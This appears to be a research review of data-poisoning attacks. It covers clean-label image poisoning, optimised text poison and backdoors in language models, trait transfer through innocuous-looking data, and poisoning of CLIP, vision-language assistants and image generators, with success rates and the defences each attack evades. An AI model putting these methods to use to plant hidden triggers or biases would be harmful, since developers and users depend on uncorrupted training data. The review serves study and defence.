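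One test of augmentation used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 1% and ε = 16. The researchers made one set of poisons for each of ten targets and trained eight new networks on each set. When neither side used augmentation, the attack always succeeded. When the victim augmented the training pictures and the attacker had not planned for it, success fell to 32.5%. When the attacker applied random shifts, crops and flips while designing the poison, success recovered to 91.25%. Some of the fragility in the benchmark's tests may therefore come from attacks that didn't account for augmentation, a routine step in training that a competent attacker could plan for.

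They also compared gradient matching with feature collision, changing only the objective and keeping the victims, the number of poisons, the pixel limit and the rest of the procedure the same. Against ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and feature collision 1%, so the choice of objective clearly matters. *MetaPoison*, run with its own full procedure, succeeded 42.5% of the time.

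On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues altered about 640 training images, or 0.05% of the total, by at most ε = 8. They trained a new ResNet-18 for each of ten targets, and in eight cases (80%) the network gave the target the attacker's label. Although 640 images are a small share of the dataset, they are about half of the training images with that label, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and all the poisons carry the same label. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that poisoning even a tenth of one ImageNet class would come to only 0.01% of the dataset.

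Results were mixed against networks the poison wasn't designed on. On the benchmark's from-scratch task, Geiping and colleagues designed poison on a single ResNet-18, and it succeeded in 45% of trials against other ResNet-18s, 36% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. Designing it on two networks of each kind raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. An attacker can therefore prepare for several likely architectures, but this result doesn't show how well the poison works if the victim uses a different one.

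The team ran a true black-box test on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded data without revealing its architecture. They uploaded ImageNet with 0.1% of the images poisoned and a looser pixel limit, ε = 32, and had the service train five models. All five models ranked the attacker's label among the five most likely for the target, but only one ranked it first. By the measure used in the rest of this section, the attack succeeded on one model in five, and it was tested on a single target. Because 0.1% of ImageNet is about the size of one class, the team probably altered nearly every picture with the attacker's label.

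### Later repetitions

These experiments date from 2020 and 2021, and other groups have since rerun gradient matching on the same kind of network. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained each victim for 160 epochs, up from 40 in the original experiments. At a poison rate of 1% and ε = 16, the attack succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 90% originally, and they attributed the drop to the longer training. That explanation is doubtful because in the most recent repetition, *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) trained for 200 epochs and got 95%.

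The spread is wider at ε = 8. With the same poison rate and ResNet-18 victims, the success rate was 45% in the benchmark, 35% for He and colleagues and 75% for Han and colleagues. The 75% figure comes from only 20 trials, so its standard error is about ten percentage points, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Small differences in the choice of targets or in the learning rate may be responsible. The benchmark paper's main criticism, that results depend on details of the set-up, therefore holds even for the strongest attack it tested, although that attack plainly works.

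The ranking of the other attacks has not changed. In the 2026 tests, Bullseye Polytope succeeded at least 95% of the time when the attacker knew the frozen layers, and feature collision succeeded between 15% and 35% of the time. He et al. found that both attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

He et al. also improved the method by nudging the surrogate's weights in the direction that hurts the attack most, then optimising the poison against the resulting network. This makes the poison less dependent on the exact weights that the victim's training reaches. At ε = 8, it raised the attack's success rate from 35% to 48%.

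### Training that weakens the poison

A victim can also change the training procedure to defend against poisoning. Differentially private training limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, so a few examples can't change the weights much. Geiping and colleagues found that this was the only existing defence that worked against their attack, but that reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than 20 percentage points.

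The loss of accuracy looked smaller in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020). Enough noise to reduce the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 1% lowered accuracy from 92% to 82%. But when the attacker knew about the noise and designed the poison for it, the success rate rose to 40%.

Their own proposal was stronger augmentation. In mixup, the victim trains on blends of two pictures with correspondingly blended labels. This reduced attack success to 45% with almost no loss of accuracy, but an attacker who planned for mixup raised it to 72%. A harsher method makes several versions of each picture with patches blacked out and trains on the one the network finds hardest. It limited even a prepared attacker to 20% but lowered accuracy by six points, so the claim in the paper's title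 that accuracy doesn't suffer applies only to the milder, less effective versions.

Poison is difficult to remove before training because it is hard to tell from clean data. When Geiping and colleagues tried a standard outlier filter, it caught only slightly more poison than random deletion would have. Han and colleagues did far better by comparing every training picture with 22 that an expert had checked. Their filter found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in each triggerless CIFAR-10 test and kept attack success at or below 5%. However, two of the 22 must be confirmed poisons, so the defender must already know about the attack and have identified some of the poisons.

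### Some targets almost always fall

All these figures are averages over randomly chosen targets, and the risk to any single target is rarely close to the average. In a version of their paper revised in September 2026, Xu and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures of planes and used gradient matching to push each one towards each of the nine wrong classes, with eight training runs per combination of picture and class. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack worked every time in 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%.

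They suspected that pictures which are easy to classify are hard to poison. To measure this, they trained clean networks many times from different starting weights and counted how often, over all epochs and runs, each picture got the right label. If M is the number of runs, N the number of epochs in each and f the network at a given point, the score for a target t with true label y is

score(t) = (1/MN) × the number of times that f(t) = y.

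Xu and colleagues used 100 runs of 40 epochs on CIFAR-10. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 plane images with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Some of the low-scoring images need little poisoning. Across all ten classes, an unpoisoned network already gave the attacker's answer in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations when they later compared wrong classes.

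In a smaller test on ten pictures at each extreme, the attack did about as well on the hardest targets with fifty times as much poison as it did on the easiest. It succeeded against the hardest targets 64% of the time at a poison rate of 1% and 73% of the time at 5%, and against the easiest targets 70% of the time at 0.1%.

The score is much less useful for pictures between the extremes. Its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.14 across 200 randomly chosen pictures of planes. On TinyImageNet, the score didn't predict which pictures were easy to poison. For one wrong class, the attack succeeded on 66% of the highest-scoring pictures, 84% of the middle group and 25% of the lowest-scoring, which should have been the easiest to poison according to the theory. Xu and colleagues suspect that their networks had learned too little from 500 pictures per class for the score to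 mean much. That is plausible, but the method still lacks support on any dataset larger than CIFAR-10.

### Four conditions for success

These attacks depend on four things, and each could be different for a foundation model.

**The attacker needs to know the victim's architecture and training procedure more than the exact training set.** Geiping and colleagues deleted a random half of the victim's ImageNet data, poison included, and the attack still worked in all five runs. After they deleted 70%, it worked in three of five. But He and colleagues saw success drop from 73% on ResNet-18 to 43% on VGG11 and 36% on a vision transformer, a type of network built quite differently from the model used to craft the poison.

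**Poisons work less well when the changes to images must be nearly invisible.** The original feature collision attack set no fixed limit on how much each pixel could change, and one of the poisoned cats that Schwarzschild and colleagues made with it was unrecognisable. When He and colleagues tested gradient matching with such a limit (ε), even its success rate fell from 73% at ε = 16 to 35% at ε = 8 and 10% at ε = 4.

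A poison built for one exact picture works less well when that picture changes. Mirroring the target picture reduced the success rate of feature collision to 7% and of convex polytope to 40%, and photographs of a real object would vary more than that. Aghakhani and colleagues designed the poison around several photographs of the target, which improved success on new photographs of the same object by over 16% without any extra poison. Attacking several unrelated targets is harder. When Geiping and colleagues divided a 1% poison rate among four of them, success per target fell from 90% to 36%, and quadrupling the poison raised it only to 65%.

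**Clean data that contradict the poison.** If correctly labelled pictures resembling the target counteract the poison, that would explain why the planes that clean networks reliably recognise were so hard to poison, and why controlling a large share of one class helps. This is the least certain of the four conditions. None of these studies varied the number of clean pictures resembling the target while keeping everything else the same, and the TinyImageNet result was the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

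## Can hidden, optimised poison be made for text?

Gradient matching and the other image attacks adjust pixels in tiny steps, but text can't be changed that gradually. A pixel value can go from 100 to 101 without anyone noticing, whereas the 101st token in a model's vocabulary usually has nothing to do with the 100th. An attacker can still calculate the direction in which to change a poisoned passage, but real words rarely match that change. Trying passages at random is hopeless, because with a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, the number of possible 256-token passages has about 1,200 digits.

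Text also has no natural equivalent of the perturbation bound ε, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting every word may preserve it.

### What "hidden" means for text

Pretraining text has no labels, so researchers use several substitutes for "clean-label", each of which defeats a different check. Fluent poison can get past filters for junk text. In instruction data, the poisoned response can be correct, which is closest to the original meaning of "clean-label". Poison can also omit the behaviour it teaches, so a developer who searches the training data for that behaviour finds nothing.

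An attack can pass one of these checks and fail the others. The first attempts to optimise poison for text produced passages that left out the target behaviour but were often barely readable.

### Swapping one token at a time

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) presented an early method in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They wanted a model to classify any review as positive if it contained a chosen phrase, such as a film title. Their method is a shorter version of *MetaPoison*'s, with one simulated training step instead of two.

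Because words are discrete, the method changes one token at a time. It starts from sentences that contain the chosen phrase and continues until it has replaced every token of the phrase. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the attacker can compute how these numbers should change to help the attack. For each replacement, the method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how well its embedding fits the computed change, tries the best 50 and keeps the one that helps most.

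Wallace and colleagues added 50 of these examples to a sentiment dataset of 67,439 (0.07%). For one film title, the trained model then classified 49% of negative test sentences containing the title as positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. With 50 examples that openly contained the title, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, so hiding the title roughly halved the success rate.

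The attack was weaker on models that write text. With 150 concealed examples among about 50,000 online comments, nearly 20% of a language model's continuations about a chosen product were negative. In translation, concealed poison caused the intended mistranslation a little over 40% of the time, and only after the researchers allowed the poison to contain one word of the targeted phrase. Unconcealed poison caused the mistranslation every time with more than 30 examples.

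These examples hide the phrase but aren't clean-label. Some of the sentiment poisons are plainly negative sentences labelled "positive", and many are not fluent English. They were still hard to find. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the training sentences by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, the top 9% contained only 18 of the 50 poisons, because genuine reviews can be oddly written too.

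The models in these tests are now outdated. Wallace and colleagues also used the same architecture for the surrogates and the victim in every test, so the experiments don't show whether the poison transfers to a different architecture.

### Gradient matching for pretraining

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested the image technique much more fully. Their method is meant to protect dataset owners, who can plant a secret in their data and later check whether somebody has trained a language model on it. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the same method to plant something harmful.

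The secret is a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one to ten random tokens. The owner could teach it most easily by writing it straight into the dataset, but a developer could then block outputs that repeat the training data. So the owner wants passages that teach the response without containing the secret.

For each secret, Bouaziz and colleagues craft 64 passages p₁ to p₆₄ that maximise

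cos(∇L(secret), Σᵢ ∇L(pᵢ)).

Here ∇L(secret) is the gradient that would train a model to give the secret response to the secret prompt, and ∇L(pᵢ) is the gradient from ordinary next-token training on passage pᵢ. Geiping and colleagues used the same objective for images, with the smuggler's bag in place of the secret.

The difficulty is that a passage has to consist of whole tokens. To get around this, the method lets each position in the passage hold a blend of tokens while the optimisation runs. Each position has a score ψᵥ for every token v in the vocabulary, and the share of token v in the blend is

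πᵥ = exp((ψᵥ + gᵥ)/τ) / Σᵤ exp((ψᵤ + gᵤ)/τ).

This formula is called the Gumbel-softmax. The gᵥ are random noise, and the constant τ controls how close the blend comes to a single token. The model can take a blend as input because it works with embeddings, and a position that is 70% one word and 30% another gets the weighted average of their embeddings. The scores can change in tiny steps, as pixel values can, so gradient descent can again be used to optimise them. At the end, the method samples one token for each position according to the final scores.

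Bouaziz and colleagues then trained new models from scratch with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights. They used 5 billion tokens of text for the two smaller sizes and 10 billion for the largest. Repeated copies of the poison made up 0.003% of the tokens. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

Their measure of success is looser than the one in the image studies. A token of the secret response counts as learned if it is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, which would happen by chance 0.04% of the time. For five-token responses, the smallest model learned 20% of the tokens, the middle one 80% and the largest 100%. The probability of the largest model's result occurring by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This shows that the poison had an effect, but not how often a user who typed the secret prompt would see the whole response.

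The results also vary more than these figures show. In another experiment with the middle-sized model, which apparently used the same amount of data and poison, accuracy was 25% instead of 80%. That experiment used a single secret, so some secrets may be much harder to teach than others.

The poison doesn't contain the complete secret. The paper also describes it as sharing no sequence of tokens with the secret, but the printed sample repeatedly contains runs of about three tokens from the end of the secret, where the response is. Some of the learning may therefore come from fragments, but fragments alone don't explain it. For comparison, Bouaziz and colleagues planted pairs of tokens, one from the prompt and one from the response, in otherwise random text. For one-token responses in the middle-sized model, the probability of the result arising by chance was 10⁻⁴ at best with these pairs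 and as low as 10⁻¹⁴ with the optimised poison. Planting the whole secret openly worked better than either method.

### Transfer and filtering

The text poison transferred better than the image attacks, which often failed when the victim's network differed from the surrogate. Bouaziz and colleagues tested every pairing of the three model sizes, and the poison had some effect even when the surrogate and the victim differed in size and slightly in architecture. Poison designed on a larger model worked better on the smallest model than poison designed on a model of the same size. The poison also worked on models trained on entirely different documents from the same sources.

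A middle-sized model with a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, still averaged 59% accuracy on five-token responses over two training runs. The change of tokenizer might have ruined the attack, since it splits the optimised passages in new places. All of the models tested are transformers, like nearly all current language models, so the attacker has less to guess than with image networks. But the models tested are tiny by current standards, and none went through post-training.

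The amount of poison mattered more than its share of the data. Bouaziz and colleagues doubled the dataset twice while keeping the poison at about 150,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed at 25% after the first doubling and fell to 20% after the second.

Filtering can stop this attack. The poison is a jumble of unrelated words, word fragments and stray punctuation. An off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every poisoned passage as low quality, and Bouaziz and colleagues say that a perplexity filter would work too. They don't report how much clean text either filter would discard, but developers routinely filter pretraining data for quality anyway. In the experiments, the researchers added the poison directly to the training data without filtering it.

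These experiments didn't test readable poison, so they don't show that it is impossible. Requiring fluent text rules out most of the passages the optimiser could otherwise choose, so readable poison would probably be weaker, just as image poison is weaker when changes to pixels are tightly limited.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Another way to get hidden poison is to have a language model write it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests again. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything besides numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often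 than before.

Nobody optimises this poison, and a human reviewer would have no reason to suspect it. But Cloud and colleagues found that it depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. When a Qwen model was trained on data from GPT-4o, the effect fell to nearly zero. The usual explanation is that models with the same starting weights share accidental links between numbers and concepts, which other models don't have. Training the student on the teacher's number patterns therefore also changes how it responds about cats. Feature collision has a similar restriction.

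Nief and colleagues found further restrictions in open models. Like Cloud and colleagues, they fine-tuned with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices, α is a scaling constant, and the rank r determines how complex the addition can be. In one experiment, a Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on data from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. When Nief and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

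The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. At rank 32, removing the default prompt after training reduced wolf mentions from 50% to 13%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. That seems right for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't disclose its training method. LoRA is also common in commercial fine-tuning, so an attack that requires it could still affect many models.

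### Poison that works across model families

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, replaced the numbers with ordinary instruction data and found that the trait then passed between unrelated models. They instructed a teacher model to keep its answers short and to feel positively about a target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher then answered the 52,000 requests in a public instruction dataset. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 telltale patterns or that another model rated as even slightly favourable to the target. The remaining answers look like normal, brief replies to questions about grammar or temperature conversion. Judged by whether the responses are correct, this is close to clean-label poison.

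They measured success by asking each student to name its favourite leader, religion and so on in 50 different wordings and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never did. With Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the attack worked in nearly all combinations with four students from three model families. The main exception was the attack promoting Stalin with GPT-4.1 as the teacher. A later test with a Gemma 3 teacher and three more students gave uneven results. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma 4 named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

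Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In the strictest filtering test, they told a judge model exactly how the attack worked and what the target was. The judge flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, although it had caught all the poison in several other published attacks. They also had a model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often, in percent, two students named the target after training on data from Gemma 3. The "random removal" column is a control in which they deleted 10% of the examples at random.

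| Student and target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 52 |

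The paper calls the reductions marginal, which is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing cut GPT-4.1 mini's average from 60% to 33%. With 50 questions per figure, differences of about ten points could be chance. No defence stopped the attack reliably. A classifier trained on actual samples of the poison eliminated the effect for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version, in which the model favours Catholicism mainly when the user mentions Reagan. The informed judge and paraphrasing also failed to stop this version. The reverse pairing, in which the model favours Reagan when the user mentions Catholicism, worked much less well.

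The attack's main weakness is the proportion of poison it needs. In the main experiments, every example in the fine-tuning set came from the biased teacher, which no web author could arrange. Adding clean examples weakens the attack, and its strength depends on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned. Bouaziz and colleagues found the opposite for their secrets.

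A reader commenting under *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a follow-up post by the same team, gives a plausible reason: clean data counteracts a general shift in opinion but not a response to a rare trigger. Nor would it counteract a response to a secret prompt of random tokens. If the reader is right, whether dilution works as a defence depends more on the attacker's goal than on how well the poison is hidden.

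Nobody has yet explained what in the data carries the preference. The attack survived both paraphrasing and the removal of answers that hint at the target, so the preference isn't carried only by the exact wording or by those answers. Answers to open-ended requests carry more of it than answers to factual questions, perhaps because open-ended requests leave the teacher more freedom. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between topics and writing styles during pretraining. They also tried to create the bias by adjusting the teacher's internal activations. The teacher then praised the target openly, but its answers usually passed less of the bias on to the students.

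### Editing existing documents

Optimisation could also help an attacker decide which training documents to change, and how. The usual tool is an *influence function*, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a measure of behaviour f, a training example z and trained weights θ, the estimate is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the attacker replaces z with an edited version z′ in a set of N examples, the predicted change in f is about (I(z′) − I(z))/N. The attacker then looks for the small edit that makes this as large as possible.

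This is closely related to gradient matching. If f is the log-probability of the attacker's desired answer and H is left out, I(z) becomes the product of the two gradients whose directions gradient matching tries to align. Leaving out H may make little difference. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Influence* that simple approximations using only first derivatives traced behaviour to training data at least as well as standard influence functions, and over 20 times faster.

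The method worked early on images. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) attacked 591 test images separately. Imperceptible changes to two of the 1,800 training images reversed the classifier's answer on 77% of the test images, and changes to ten reversed it on all but one. For text, *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) proposed using influence only to choose which training summaries to replace with contradictory or toxic ones, and did not try to keep the edits small.

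*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested small edits to both images and text. On CIFAR-10, editing 0.2% of the training images could compete with inserting openly mislabelled examples. Rosser and colleagues also report that the edits transferred across architectures. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects on language models faded with longer training.

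One likely reason is that influence estimates are poor predictors of what happens when a language model is retrained. Luo and colleagues tested this on four open models with one to seven billion parameters. They used influence scores to pick the 2.5% of instruction data that should most affect whether a model declines unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. The problem also affects defenders, since *Delta-Influence* reports that leading influence methods often fail to trace a poisoned model's behaviour back to the poisoned data.

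The scores were still useful for choosing examples. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the responses to the selected requests as refusals, the models refused far more often, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. Rewriting the responses to give an answer had the opposite effect. An attacker could therefore use influence scores to make each poisoned example more effective, but the poison would no longer be hidden, because the rewritten responses openly show the behaviour.

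## What happens when the victim learns from images and text together?

Among foundation models, those that learn from images and text together are the most similar to image classifiers. They still take in pixels, so an attacker can still try the old methods of changing those pixels by tiny amounts. But each image comes with a caption or an answer, often supplied by the same person. An attacker who can write false text may not need fragile pixel patterns.

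### Captions that anyone can write

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and captions on the web. It consists of two networks. One, f, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other, g, turns a caption into a list of the same length. Contrastive training makes the two embeddings agree when a picture and a caption belong together and disagree when they don't. For a batch of pictures aᵢ with captions bᵢ, it lowers the average of

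−log [ exp(⟨f(aᵢ), g(bᵢ)⟩/τ) / Σⱼ exp(⟨f(aᵢ), g(bⱼ)⟩/τ) ],

plus the same expression with pictures and captions swapped. Here ⟨f(a), g(b)⟩ measures how well two embeddings agree, and τ controls how much small differences in agreement matter. To classify a new picture x, the user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the class whose description agrees best with f(x). This is called zero-shot classification.

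The caption serves as the label, but airport staff don't check it, so a smuggler can post a picture of the bag itself with a caption that calls it harmless. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) tested this attack by pairing a target picture with several captions that describe the wrong class. The captions need to vary because training can make a false pair agree by moving either the picture's embedding or the caption's, and only moving the picture's helps the attacker. When one picture has many different captions, moving the picture's embedding is the easier way to make them agree.

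They trained 32 CLIP-style models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web pictures, choosing the target pictures and wrong classes at random. With three poisoned pairs, the model picked the attacker's class out of 1,000 in 40% of attacks. A backdoor took about a hundred times as many poisoned pairs. When 300 training pictures carried a small patch and a caption naming the attacker's class, adding the patch to new pictures made the model pick that class 50% of the time.

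Three pairs can be enough partly because the target picture is itself in the training set, so the model only has to memorise it. The clean-label attacks on classifiers had to change how the network classified a picture it had never seen. Carlini and Terzis didn't test whether a second photo of the same object would also fool the model. The backdoor has to work on unfamiliar pictures, which may be why it needs more poison.

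### Does a handful suffice at web scale?

An example from Carlini and Terzis suggests that a dataset of 15 million pictures is much harder to poison than one of 3 million. Fifteen poisoned pairs succeeded only 20% of the time on the larger dataset, while 3 pairs succeeded 40% of the time on the smaller one. Carlini and Terzis nevertheless write that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison.

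*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which Carlini co-wrote, tested an attack on a dataset of 400 million pictures. The attacker takes over expired web addresses that the dataset still points to, and can replace the pictures but not the captions. To create false pairings, the attacker chooses addresses whose captions already name the desired class. Replacing 1,000 pictures changed the target's class as intended 60% of the time. The poison rate was 0.00025%, only 2.5 times that of the three-pair attack, but the poison count was over 300 times as high. The result comes from a single model and the attacker couldn't write captions, so it's unclear how much of the increase in poison count is due to the size of the dataset.

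Backdoors seem to depend less on dataset size. Carlini and Terzis measured how similarly the model represents two pictures that both carry the patch, because measuring success rates for every setting would have required training too many models. With 300 poisoned pictures, this similarity stayed about the same as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pictures. With 75, it fell once the dataset passed a million. Larger networks were easier to backdoor. One with a million weights never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did. This counts against the idea that neural networks in general resist small amounts of bad data.

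The damage can spread to other systems that use the embeddings. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), the poison changes how the model represents pictures, as well as where it draws the line between classes. However, in some of Carlini and Terzis's tests, the backdoor worked in zero-shot classification but not in a new classifier trained on the same embeddings.

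These experiments used small models by current standards, but false captions are still the standard threat in research on defending CLIP, for example in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025). Backdoors of this kind are easy to find. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoned images have unusually few close neighbours in the embedding space. A standard outlier detector can use this to clean a dataset of millions of image-text pairs in 15 minutes on four GPUs. The detector also found an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions that a popular open model had learned.

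A filter against three-pair attacks would have to be nearly perfect, because missing three pairs out of 3 million could be enough for an attack to succeed. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) includes a suitably strict measure for backdoor detectors, the number of clean pairs a detector throws out if it has to catch every poisoned one.

### Assistants that answer questions about pictures

A vision-language assistant connects an image encoder like CLIP's to a language model. During instruction tuning, developers typically freeze the encoder and train the rest on images paired with carefully written text. False pairings are riskier for the attacker here because these datasets are smaller and people are more likely to check them. But the frozen encoder gives the attacker fixed features to target, and feature collision works best when features are fixed.

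In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used feature collision to make an assistant mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. They changed each pixel in photos of Biden by at most ε = 8, so that the encoder represented each photo much as it represents a photo of Trump, and paired the photos with text that accurately describes Biden. Each pair looks to a reviewer like an ordinary photo with a correct description, but it trains the model to write about Biden when it receives Trump's features.

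The victim was LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant from 2023, trained on 3,500 clean picture descriptions. An attempt counted as a success if the model's answer named the wrong concept and not the right one. With 30 poisons, the attack succeeded over 60% of the time. With 50, a poison rate of 1.4%, it succeeded over 95% of the time on the Trump task and over 80% on a second task, which was to make the model mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light.

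Those rates come from tests on 200 photos per concept that the attacker hadn't used. Xu and colleagues built their poisons from many different photos of Trump, so the attack didn't depend on one exact picture, as the classifier poisons did. They also had little clean data to overcome, since presumably few of the 3,500 general descriptions were of pictures of him.

They also tried to change opinions by making the model describe junk food as healthy or video games as good for physical health. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human raters 99% of the time. The video-game result is less impressive than it looks because the unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer for about half the pictures.

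The team then ran several of the tests that had hurt the classifier attacks. The attack still worked on all four tasks when the victim randomly resized and cropped the training pictures, and it worked better when the attacker planned for this. JPEG compression stopped it on one of the four tasks. Poisons designed on two other assistants with different image encoders were weaker but mostly still worked. The exception was the junk-food attack designed on one of them, MiniGPT-v2, where adding more poison didn't steadily raise the success rate.

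*CBV* (2026) built clean-label backdoors for four newer assistants, including Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, and found these backdoors about as effective as ones that use mismatched images and text.

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) moved the attack to preference training, where each example has a picture, a question, a better answer and a worse one. A poisoned example might show a blue car and ask for its colour, with "blue" as the better answer and "red" as the worse, so everything a reviewer can read is correct. The attacker uses gradient matching, with ε = 8, so that training on the blue car pushes the model towards calling red cars blue.

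Jian and Yang compared this with an undisguised attack, which takes unaltered pictures of red cars and swaps the better and worse answers. The table shows the percentage of new pictures for which Qwen3-VL-2B gave the attacker's answer. The poison rate was 5% for the cars and 2% for the other two tasks.

| Poison | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
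| Correct answers, gradient matching | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
| Swapped answers, unaltered pictures | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |
| Correct answers, feature collision | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Correct answers, random pixel noise | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Hiding the poison lowered the attack's success rate by at most four percentage points, far less than the drop Wallace and colleagues saw when they hid a film title in text. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version of the same model was easier to fool about cars, though harder to fool about traffic lights, so size did not reliably protect against the attack.

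The main limitation is that the attacker had the exact weights the victim started training from. That is realistic when a company adapts a public model, but not for the models that OpenAI or Anthropic keep private. Jian and Yang report that the poison transfers between models, but all the results in the table are white-box.

Feature collision nearly failed here, which is odd given how well it worked in *Shadowcast*. Jian and Yang suggest this is because preference training involves finer distinctions than class labels do. But *Shadowcast* also used different models, longer texts and a different kind of training, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

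### Few pictures for each concept

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn in the other direction, from a caption to a picture. They train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or more, so poisoning even 1% of the data would take millions of poisoned pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued in *Nightshade* that an attacker need not poison that much, because making the word "dog" produce cats mainly requires outweighing the training pictures of dogs and similar animals. In a popular set of 600 million pictures, only about 0.1% of the captions mention a dog, and over 92% of the nouns they checked each appear with fewer than 0.04% of the pictures.

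The first experiments used openly false pairs, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. The attack was tested on one model trained from scratch on a million pairs and three pretrained models, each updated with 100,000 new pairs. With 1,000 false pairs, it succeeded over 90% of the time. This measure is loose because a generated picture counts as a success if a CLIP classifier assigns it to any concept other than the one in the prompt, even if it doesn't show the concept the attacker chose. Clean models produce such mismatches less than 8% of the time.

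Nightshade itself hides the false pairing. It takes a real photo of a dog with a matching caption and alters the pixels until the generator's image encoder represents the photo much like a picture of a cat. It limits how different the photo may look to a person, rather than using ε. It also makes the poisons resemble one another by choosing captions that focus on the concept and using typical cat pictures as targets. The poisons therefore all pull the model in the same direction, while clean pictures of dogs vary a lot and pull it in many. Fifty poisons achieved a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 achieved over 84%.

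Shan and colleagues then varied the amount of clean data about the target concept, which none of the classifier studies had done. The number of poison samples needed for 90% success rose in proportion to that amount, averaging 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. **So success here depends on the poison's share of the data on its own subject, not on the poison count or the overall poison rate.** This supports the view that clean data protects a model from a change to its ordinary behaviour by contradicting the poison.

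The model trained from scratch had seen about 2,260 clean pictures per concept, and 2% of that is 45. The pretrained models had seen an average of 986,000 per concept. If the 2% ratio held for a model trained from scratch on that much data, the attacker would need almost 20,000 poisons per concept. Two hundred were enough in the experiments, presumably because they came in a later update, and an update of 100,000 pictures would contain only about 100 captions that mention dogs.

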